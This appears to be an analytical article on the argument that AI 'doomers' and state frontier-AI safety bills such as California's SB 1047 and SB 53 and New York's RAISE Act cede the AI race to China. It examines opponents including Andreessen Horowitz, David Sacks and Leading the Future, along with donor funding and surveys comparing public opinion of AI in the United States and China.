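# The claim that AI "doomers" and state AI safety laws hand the lead to China

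## The bills, the label and the argument in outline

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and other American states have proposed laws that put safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Opponents of these state frontier bills have raised many objections, including the burden on small developers and the overlap between different states' rules. Two objections often appear together. One is that the sponsors and their allies are "doomers", people carried away by an irrational fear of AI. The other is the China argument, that regulating American AI developers lets China take the lead in AI. An opponent who uses both against the same bill, sponsor or advocate is making the paired charge. The accusation is that people have put the country at risk by trying to protect the public from an imaginary danger.

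### The word "doomer"

According to AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an AI doomer is someone who worries that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and people who think little of such worries often use the word as an insult. The term covers very different opinions. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and even heads of AI laboratories think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, think it is highly probable but still worth fighting. In arguments about climate change, "doomer" usually means a fatalist who thinks catastrophe is inevitable and gives up, but AISafety.info considers such fatalism uncommon among people who worry about AI.

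The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008 people on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would start its final decline, were using it for members who expected society to collapse afterwards. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, wrote that many in the peak-oil community disliked the label, but admitted that a lot of them, himself included, did have an apocalyptic bent. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the "Doomer" as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, and a year later the word reached a general audience through a quarrel over climate pessimism. By the time it was applied to people who worry about AI, it already suggested despair and a certain kind of online gloom.

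Most people called doomers seem not to want the label. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three objections to it. First, the label turns a belief based on present evidence into an identity, and people defend identities more stubbornly than beliefs. Second, outsiders use it far more often than the people it describes. Third, it has no settled meaning. The essayist had taken it to mean someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 80 percent, but asked a few people at a party and got several other definitions. The second point is an impression unsupported by a survey, and the essayist concedes that people among like-minded friends have little need to name themselves.

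Some critics say they use "doomer" because they have no other accurate word for the people who warn that AI could cause extinction. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile account, points out that most of this camp first called themselves advocates of "AI safety", until groups with concerns smaller than extinction took up the same name. The word is not always used with hostility. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review*, uses it for a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts. The interviewees include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field.

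The vagueness of "doomer" matters for the argument over the bills because the word conflates how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is with what that person wants governments to do about it. Rob Bensinger has proposed separate vocabularies for the two. His scale for the likelihood of doom runs from "fractionalists", who put it below 2 percent, through the "wary" (2 to 20 percent) and the "alarmed" (20 to 80 percent) to the "grim". Someone at the low end could, without inconsistency, support a cheap safety law that someone at the high end thinks is useless.

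### The three bills

The first of the bills was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in California in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a very large model, to be able to shut the model down, and to take reasonable care that it did not cause or enable mass casualties or similar harm. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate passed it on August 29, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

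In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not mention China. He agreed with Wiener that the risk exists, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener welcomed that agreement and rejected as absurd any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. It also listed the bill's supporters, including Hinton and Bengio, and three outside groups that had formally sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice.

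SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group, whose report informed the new bill, and in July 2025 Wiener proposed the main transparency provisions as amendments to a bill already before the legislature. Newsom signed it later that year as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, The New Republic, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but they do not need the state's approval to release a model. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute this emphasis on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, whose liability provisions were among its most controversial.

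Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with agreed amendments. Like SB 53, it centers on published safety plans and incident reports. The June version would also have barred developers from deploying a model in New York if it posed an unreasonable risk of very large harm.

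### The main opponents

The Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has since joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Taylor 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*).

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It started in August 2025 with $100 million, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The China argument appeared in its launch announcement, which promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*).

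David Sacks, a technology investor and fundraiser for Donald Trump, has been the most prominent opponent inside government. Trump chose him in December 2024 to guide federal policy on AI and cryptocurrency (Fortune, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). The job was limited to 130 days of service, which Sacks spread over more than a year. He left it in March 2026 to co-chair the science and technology council (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). In a September 2026 interview, he called the fear of AI a growing panic (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, became AI czar in October 2026 (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

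Many people opposed these bills without making the paired charge, including Newsom and eight members of Congress from California who asked him to veto SB 1047. According to The New Republic, the members complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Their complaint overlaps with the doomer half of the charge, but it is about priorities and suggests a different law as the remedy.

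### The paired charge as an argument

Both halves were present in the case against SB 1047. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, record that opponents attributed the bill to alarmist fantasies and also warned that it would damage American competitiveness. Sacks later joined the two in a single thought, that the United States could lose the AI race through too much pessimism, which became the headline of Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. Speakers rarely spell out the steps between the pessimism and the defeat. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

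1. The catastrophes that the sponsors fear are unreal, so the bills buy no safety.
2. The bills slow American developers.
3. The American lead over China is so small that this slowdown decides who is ahead.
4. China will not bind its own developers in the same way.

The conclusion is that the sponsors hand China the lead, whatever they intend. The four premises don't require a sponsor to be disloyal or in Beijing's pay, which is a separate accusation that needs its own evidence.

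The argument about the race needs premises 2, 3 and 4 all to be true. If a bill mostly obliges developers to publish documents that they publish anyway, it may not slow them noticeably. If the lead is long, a small delay shortens it without reversing it. If China puts equal burdens on its own companies, both sides are delayed and the order need not change. All three premises are factual claims about matters such as compliance costs, the relative strength of models and the content of Chinese regulations, so their truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of doomers. A person could accept or reject all three whether or not they expect extinction.

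Why, then, do opponents bother with the label? Some simple algebra helps. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if the bill fails, *r* the fraction of that chance that the bill would remove, and *D* the damage the catastrophe would do. The safety benefit of the bill is then *p* × *r* × *D*. Let *q* be the added chance that the bill costs the United States its lead, and *L* the loss to the country if that happens. Leaving aside smaller costs such as paperwork, the bill is worth having when

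*p* × *r* × *D* > *q* × *L*.

The label sets *p* at zero, which removes the whole left side, so any downside defeats the bill, however small *q* is. The China argument enlarges the right side by substituting the prospect of national defeat for the modest expense of complying with a statute. Neither argument is strong without the other. If opponents showed only that the feared catastrophe was imaginary, they would have shown that the bill wasted some money and effort, which is true of many laws and seldom provokes much opposition. They would still have to weigh the bill's benefits to the country if all they showed was that it carried some risk in the race.

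Once *p* is above zero, a bill's harm to the US position in the race is not enough to decide whether to pass it. If, for illustration, a bill lowered the chance of a mass-casualty attack by one percentage point and raised the chance of losing the lead by the same amount, the decision would depend on which outcome was worse and how much anyone trusted either number. Kohler and Klaus ask for roughly this kind of comparison. They want opponents of regulation to state how severe, likely and imminent they expect the harms to be, and proponents to state how far they are prepared to burden or curtail the development of models.

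The benefit is also zero if *r* is zero, which means the danger is real but the bill does nothing about it. Newsom's complaint about a false sense of security is close to this argument. It is a more respectable objection than the "doomer" label because it concerns what the bill would do, not its author's temperament.

Premise 1 also has to cover less extreme harms than the word "doomer" suggests. The harms SB 1047 named included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. Someone can regard extinction by AI as science fiction and still think an attack of that size quite possible, so ridiculing the extinction scenario does not address most of the bill's stated purpose. The label also fits some of the people awkwardly. Wiener has described himself as a "fan" of AI who wants it to help solve the world's problems.

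The two halves of the argument are also in some tension. *L* is very large only if AI is powerful enough to shift economic and military strength from one country to another, and such a technology is harder to dismiss as harmless when criminals use it or its controls fail. An opponent can consistently hold that AI will be immensely powerful and that its developers will keep it under control. But that is a factual claim about *p*, and calling the other side doomers is not evidence for it.

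The New Republic alleges a different inconsistency. Sacks pushed to loosen export controls, the government limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the magazine argues that nobody can consistently favor those sales while opposing regulation on the ground that America must beat China. This gives some reason to question Sacks's motives, though a defender could answer that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. The argument doesn't affect whether the four premises are true, because that doesn't depend on who puts them forward.

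## How opponents joined the two charges, 2023 to 2026

Both charges appeared in a single text before Scott Wiener had published even an outline of SB 1047. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published on June 6, 2023, dismissed most fears about AI as hysteria and named Chinese dominance as AI's greatest danger. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, described it the same day as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

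### Andreessen's essay

Andreessen calls the public fear of AI a "moral panic" of the kind he thinks every important technology since electric lighting has set off. He allows that such a panic can begin with a legitimate concern, but he considers it inherently irrational because it inflates the concern until serious problems become harder to confront.

Andreessen sorts the people who ask for regulation into two groups, using an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, and "Bootleggers" made fortunes selling it illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely expect a catastrophe, while the Bootleggers are chief executives who hope that rules will protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He complains that the Bootleggers win, as he says the big banks did under the Dodd-Frank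 financial reforms of 2010, so on this account sincere campaigners do harm even when they are right.

Andreessen goes on to question the credibility of almost everyone who warns about AI. He writes that professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", so he counts them as Bootleggers. He suspects that developers who warn about their own work are boasting while seeming to confess, as he thinks Robert Oppenheimer did about the atomic bomb. He also calls AI risk a cult that resembles apocalyptic religious movements.

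Andreessen concedes that impugning motives is not enough, so he also argues on the merits. He says AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also says that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis, and asks what evidence would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near. Those are fair questions for anyone who writes a safety law. The toaster comparison is weaker, because a system could do great damage through a badly specified task or a malicious user without being alive or wanting anything. The writer Alan Jacobs, who published hostile notes on Andreessen's essay, also sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but complains that Andreessen addressed that question mainly by calling people names.

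Andreessen's essay stretches the word "doomer" to cover people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect automation to destroy jobs. By that usage, the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 because it neglected misinformation would also be doomers.

Andreessen examines five common fears about AI and accepts one, that it will help people with bad intentions, from ordinary criminals to hostile states, do more harm. He would respond by enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defense. This concession matters for the state bills because malicious users could cause most of the harms that SB 1047 named, such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. For these harms he leaves *p*, the chance of a catastrophe, above zero but comes close to saying that *r* is zero, since he argues that the conduct is already illegal and that nobody can stop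 the spread of the underlying mathematics.

China is the last risk he discusses, and he considers it real and "probably the scariest". He ranks Chinese dominance above every other danger because, he writes, the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for authoritarian control of its population and intends to spread this vision abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. His strategy is the one he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He then joins the two charges in a single sentence, urging the West to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can" instead of letting "ungrounded panics" put it on the defensive.

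Andreessen does not estimate how far ahead the United States is or how much any particular rule would slow it. The proposals he attacks include a ban on AI development and military strikes on data centers. He hardly needed estimates to argue that a ban would endanger the American lead if China did not adopt one too, but opponents need them to make the same argument against a requirement to publish a safety plan.

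He also describes AI as likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which fits awkwardly with his toaster comparison. The paired charge contains the same tension between playing down the technology's dangers and fearing what a rival would do with it.

### The campaign against SB 1047

With SB 1047, Andreessen's firm, a16z, had a specific bill to oppose. In 2024 the firm mostly made the two charges separately, to different audiences.

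Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, came closest to making both charges at once. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on June 19, 2024, he called the safety concerns behind the bill "largely science fiction". He thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and build weapons, or turn into Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He also said that "adversarial countries" were not slowing their own innovation, so the bill amounted to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". He didn't use the words "doomer" or "China", but his argument is recognizably Andreessen's.

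Midha also argued against the bill on safety grounds. He accepted that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and he wanted the country to invest in AI systems that defend against them. He thought the bill would hold back the innovation that makes such defenses possible. If so, *r* is negative and the bill increases the danger it is meant to reduce, so it would fail on safety grounds regardless of the China argument. However, he offered no evidence on how large this effect would be, and it is hard to see why having to test its largest models would make a developer stop working on cyberdefense.

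Opponents made the China argument most plainly on stopsb1047.com, a website a16z paid for. There the campaign asked Californians to contact their Assembly members and warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The argument was common by mid-July 2024, when Goldman, in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, listed it among the opponents' usual objections, after vague drafting, uncertain liability and the burden on start-ups.

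In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), published on July 1, Wiener objected to claims that a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had made in letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. He denied that developers would go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases, and that companies could escape it by leaving California. He did not mention China, and neither did Lovely in *Lies and deception*, an article that accused a16z of repeated falsehoods about the bill. Both may have thought the China claim too general to refute, since a prediction about which country will lead in AI is much harder to test than a claim that a bill contains a prison term.

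The firm's most formal statement was the 14-page letter that a16z (2024) sent Wiener on August 2, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter was courteous. The firm said it was confident that Wiener meant to protect Californians, which it called a "laudable goal", and it called nobody a doomer. But it objected to Wiener's "characterization of us as fearmongers". By this point each side was accusing the other of frightening people, and Wiener had described the warning about prison as a scare tactic.

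The letter mentions China in two passages. Near the beginning, the firm wrote that foreign companies, "and in particular Chinese companies", were rapidly catching up with the most advanced American models, citing a *New York Times* report from the previous week. This is the third premise of the paired charge, that the lead is small. The firm concluded that this was the worst time to impose unproven burdens on the field, but it did not try in the letter to relate the size of those burdens to the size of the lead.

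In the other passage, the firm warned of losing developers to other states and countries, "including China", and noted that the US government had already designated China a country of concern. Its evidence does not support the warning about China, because it named no developer that had moved there or considered doing so. Its examples of companies expanding or moving outside California are Apple, HP and Tesla, which went to places such as North Carolina and Texas. Its foreign examples are Apple and Meta, which had held back some AI products from the European Union. Developers might well prefer Texas to California, but moving there would not change the American lead.

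Most of the letter concerns the cost threshold, the perjury clause, the shutdown requirement, the treatment of open-source models and the Constitution's limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. Without its two China passages, the letter would still contain nearly all of the firm's case. The firm introduced itself as an investor in nearly 100 AI companies. Under Andreessen's own test for Bootleggers, that is a reason to treat its statements with caution, though it doesn't make them wrong.

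The doomer half of the charge was much more prominent in the partners' podcasts. On August 28, as the bill cleared the Assembly, Sriram Krishnan released *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a conversation with Martin Casado, a fellow partner at the firm who had led much of the public opposition. Krishnan's wife and co-host, Aarthi Ramamurthy, asked who was funding the push for AI safety laws. Casado replied that it was "the classic Baptist and Bootleggers that Marc likes to talk about". He traced the bill's backers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and then to what he called a "Doomer line" funded by billionaires. He named Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz, Reid Hoffman and Jaan Tallinn as funders, and tied the movement to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes risks to humanity's survival especially seriously.

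Part of this has independent support. Goldman reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, funded the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was a prominent supporter of the bill. Casado considered the funders sincere ("I think they really believe", he said) but was harsher about Wiener, whom he called a rogue politician with no background in the subject. Krishnan described the bill as the work of a "minor extremist school of thought" that happened to have found someone in power.

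In nearly an hour, neither man mentioned China. They came closest when Krishnan summarized a letter in which OpenAI objected that the bill would hurt innovation and national security. The firm had told a legislator that the bill would weaken the country against China, and its partners were now telling founders and investors that doomers had written it. Both charges appeared in the campaign, but rarely in the same place, probably because they were meant for different audiences. Accusing the legislator of extremism would do little good in a letter to him, and founders who feared for their companies did not need a geopolitical reason to oppose the bill.

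Casado also wanted evidence of "marginal risk", meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with ordinary software and a network connection. He said that researchers had not yet measured it, and he denied that the amount of computation used to train a model had anything to do with how dangerous it was. He favored funding research into marginal risk and regulating specific uses such as deepfakes. He also forecast that models were already slowing down, as he said computer systems always do. The forecast was wrong. It also fit poorly with the firm's letter, because if progress levels off, the followers catch up with the leader whatever California does.

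Others used a milder version of the label. When somebody posted a list of the bill's supporters that were linked to effective altruism, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman used the word "doomers" in reporting this fight, but to describe how the debate looked from outside, and did not attribute it to Tan or any other opponent.

### American Edge's advertisements

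A separate campaign in 2024 used the China argument without the "doomer" label. The American Edge Project is an advocacy group that received $38 million from Meta, Facebook's owner, in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. It ran more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation between February and June 2024, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, which took its figures from Meta's ad library. The ads cost between $150,000 and $190,000, and between 6 and 7.5 million people saw them.

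The advertisements repeatedly claimed that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States in AI. In one of them, American Edge called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group also supplied a template letter for people to send to their representatives, which warned that China was "accelerating its lead" in AI patent filings. The number of patent filings is very weak evidence of whose models are best, and if China was already extending its lead, a future law could not hand it the lead.

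American Edge's advertisements were only loosely connected to the state bills. The group did not name the legislation it opposed, and its template letter referred to laws "in Washington". Doug Kelly, its chief executive, told Transformer that the aim was to inform people about a $1.4 trillion Chinese plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader. The advertisements were alarmist, with sirens and the words "URGENT ALERT", but they did not mention AI "doomers". American Edge made the connection to state law later, in 2025, when it advertised on Facebook and television and Kelly argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead, as Transformer reported in its article on the race.

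### Leading the Future and David Sacks

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to make the China argument much more persuasive. Trump had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In a remark quoted by Transformer, Sacks, newly in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that R1 proved the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The remark contains the second and fourth premises of the paired charge, that rules slow American developers and that China will not bind its own. This argument does not depend on anyone being a doomer. Sacks was talking about a federal order, not state laws, and he did not say which of its provisions had slowed any company.

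Casado and Midha appeared that August in a16z Podcast's *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), an episode about how Washington went from wanting to pause AI to wanting to win a race. The firm's description says the episode covers how "doomerism" captured the debate, and lists China's rapid progress among the reasons the story changed. A year earlier, the two a16z partners had kept these subjects largely apart. Now they could present them as one sequence, in which fearful people had held the country back until Chinese competition made it see its mistake.

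The super PAC Leading the Future began work in the same month. At its founding, it promised to oppose policies that helped China and to support candidates who favored what it called a pro-AI agenda. In November 2025, it chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first target. It said the act would "open the door for China". The bill then was still the June version, which barred deploying unreasonably risky models, so the super PAC was objecting to a stronger bill than the one Governor Hochul signed a month later.

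Neither of the super PAC's statements about China attacks doomers. The doomer charge in these months came mostly from Sacks, who has also posted about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sacks went further than Andreessen, who had described the frightened believers and the calculating executives he called Bootleggers as separate people who happened to want the same law, by accusing one company of spreading the fear in order to profit from the law.

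Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before, so Sacks had some reason to connect it with state legislation. His account fits SB 1047 less well. Goldman reported that in June 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said regulation like that bill's was premature. Two months later Casado complained that the company's position was so noncommittal that it "probably cancels itself out". It would also be particularly hard to accuse Amodei of helping China. He fears that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily, and has therefore called for tighter export controls, while Sacks wanted looser ones.

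Sacks spoke about both subjects at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In the *Fortune* headline about those remarks, only "lose the AI race" and "pessimism" are his words. *Fortune* added "because of too much", which turns his worry about the race and his complaint about the public mood into cause and effect. That paraphrase may be fair, but it should not be quoted as something Sacks said. "Pessimism" is also milder than "doomer", and it describes a whole population better than it does a bill's sponsors.

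He was more pointed in July 2026, when he was no longer czar, and blamed "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Andreessen had blamed the same things, panic and self-interested companies, in an essay three years earlier. But hysteria and regulatory capture are separate explanations of why a law exists, and they need separate evidence. If a company has captured the legislature, the law should contain provisions that favor it over its competitors. Panic would more likely produce a law that burdens everyone for no good reason.

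### Research on the race story

The China argument is older than the dispute over doomers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth researcher have traced how the American technology industry used the story of a race with China, and one of them described much of this work in an article for Transformer. They date the story to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He testified after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and nobody at the hearing proposed regulating frontier models.

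Companies have also used the rivalry with China to ask for money and looser rules. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build AI as capable as a human, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official decided that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, warned about China while winning large Pentagon contracts. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support each of its proposals, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

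This record is good evidence that the race story is useful to the people who tell it, but weaker evidence that they don't believe it. Even by the article's account, some advocates of the story are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. This distinction is close to the one Andreessen drew between Baptists and Bootleggers, but it applies to his own side.

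Under President Biden, people who worried about catastrophic AI also did a great deal to spread the race story, so it did not come only from opponents of regulation. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford before helping to shape the export controls of 2022, and two research organizations that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much AI safety work. Amodei called for democracies to scale up quickly while denying chips to their rivals. These people accepted that the race was real and dangerous, and many also wanted safety rules. A person can believe in the race without accepting the second premise, that a given state law would slow American developers.

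The researchers go further and argue that the story misdescribes China. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. This evidence is a useful correction to talk of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it only partly answers the China argument. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level AI, and a Chinese company could take the lead without the government having planned it.

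Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Casado and others have in mind when they talk about billionaire-funded doomers. Hashim, one of the researchers, is also Transformer's editor. The dated quotations are easy to check, and they hold up regardless of who funded the research. The judgment that the race is overstated is more open to dispute, because it depends on how one reads Chinese policy documents and how much weight one gives Chinese companies' ambitions.

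## Whether public fear of AI was manufactured and weakens the United States

In November 2025 David Sacks argued that doomers were causing America to lose the AI race. He wrote on X that wealthy donors had paid to make Americans pessimistic about AI. He called the donors and the groups they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and their grants "propaganda money", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Two months later, at Davos, he called American pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" (Fortune, 2026).

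This account is right only if the donations changed Americans' opinions of AI and those opinions slow the country down. Sacks cited more than $1 billion in donations and a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm. Both figures are real, but neither shows whether the donations caused the difference in the poll.

### What the billion dollars counts

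The $1 billion figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud after FTX collapsed in 2022. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement to restrict AI is "a top down one" and has no grassroots base.

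Weiss-Blatt explained the sum in a post on X, which is reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. Both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it gives about $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion, which she rounded to "over $1 billion". The institute therefore accounts for between 43 and 57 percent of the total.

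The total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, a much wider category than publicity. Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt calls by far the largest donor, has paid for technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Whatever the merits of such grants, they are unlikely to frighten the public. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay, gives a larger number, $1.25 billion deployed in 2025 by six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism. Effective altruists also give heavily to global health, so that number does not measure spending on AI alone.

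Sacks is right that a network of like-minded donors exists and that some of the groups try to persuade the public. The network is publicly documented, and Campos and Schiff's academic chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treats it as a branch of philanthropy. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation of groups, including ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, that work with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligent machines subjugating or destroying humanity. This is the best evidence for Sacks's account, because it describes an organized campaign with the message he complains about, but it doesn't show how many people the campaign convinced.

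Open Philanthropy answered that it was strongly in favor of technological progress and that AI "also poses some unprecedented risks". It said leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest, and that a warning isn't wrong just because some rich people agree with it.

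Weiss-Blatt's view of public opinion fits badly with the use Sacks made of her research. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a listing of her newsletter, includes her headline that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings" and her remark that years of "human extinction" narratives had failed to resonate. She can consistently believe that donors built the movement from the top and that it failed to persuade people, but Sacks's argument depends on it having persuaded them.

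### What the surveys asked

The 83 and 39 percent figures in Stanford University's annual AI Index come from the polling firm Ipsos, which asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The statement doesn't mention catastrophe or the race with China. It also doesn't specify a product, so one person might answer about chatbots and another about face recognition.

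The gap persists in newer figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. *China's Last Bus*, an Asterisk essay on Chinese attitudes to AI, reports that more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. Stanford notes that Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China separately and may not have published them in its own reports.

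*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, found a somewhat smaller gap. The survey, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, named a specific application of AI and asked, "For you personally, how do the benefits of AI compare to the risks?" In China, 69 percent said the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States.

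Both surveys were online, which tends to overrepresent young, urban and educated people in poorer countries, and Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is skewed this way. The skew probably raises the Chinese figure, since across all countries in the 2021 Ipsos survey, 59 percent of highly educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, against 45 percent of the least educated. But that 14-point difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 40 points between the countries. Stanford also reports that the differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remain after controlling for age and education.

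### Whether the money explains American doubts

Americans were already doubtful about AI about a year before ChatGPT was released. In a survey from November and December 2021, reported in Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), only 35 percent of Americans agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 78 percent of Chinese respondents. That 43-point gap is nearly the same as the 44-point gap in the figures Sacks cited.

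American optimism thus rose by four points over the years in which the doomers were supposedly destroying it. The donors might have prevented a larger rise, but Sacks offered no evidence that they did. He could also point out that the funding began before the survey. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* reports that Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. The 2021 survey therefore can't rule out all donor influence, but it does rule out the influencer campaigns and the publicity that followed ChatGPT as the origin of the gap, because both came later.

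Other rich countries provide a second test. Americans don't stand out as more pessimistic about AI than people in countries where American donors were less active, as they should if the donors had made them unusually pessimistic.

| Country | Ipsos, late 2021: more benefits than drawbacks | University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25: benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 69% |
| India | 71% | 55% |
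| Great Britain | 38% | 37% |
| Germany | 37% | 37% |
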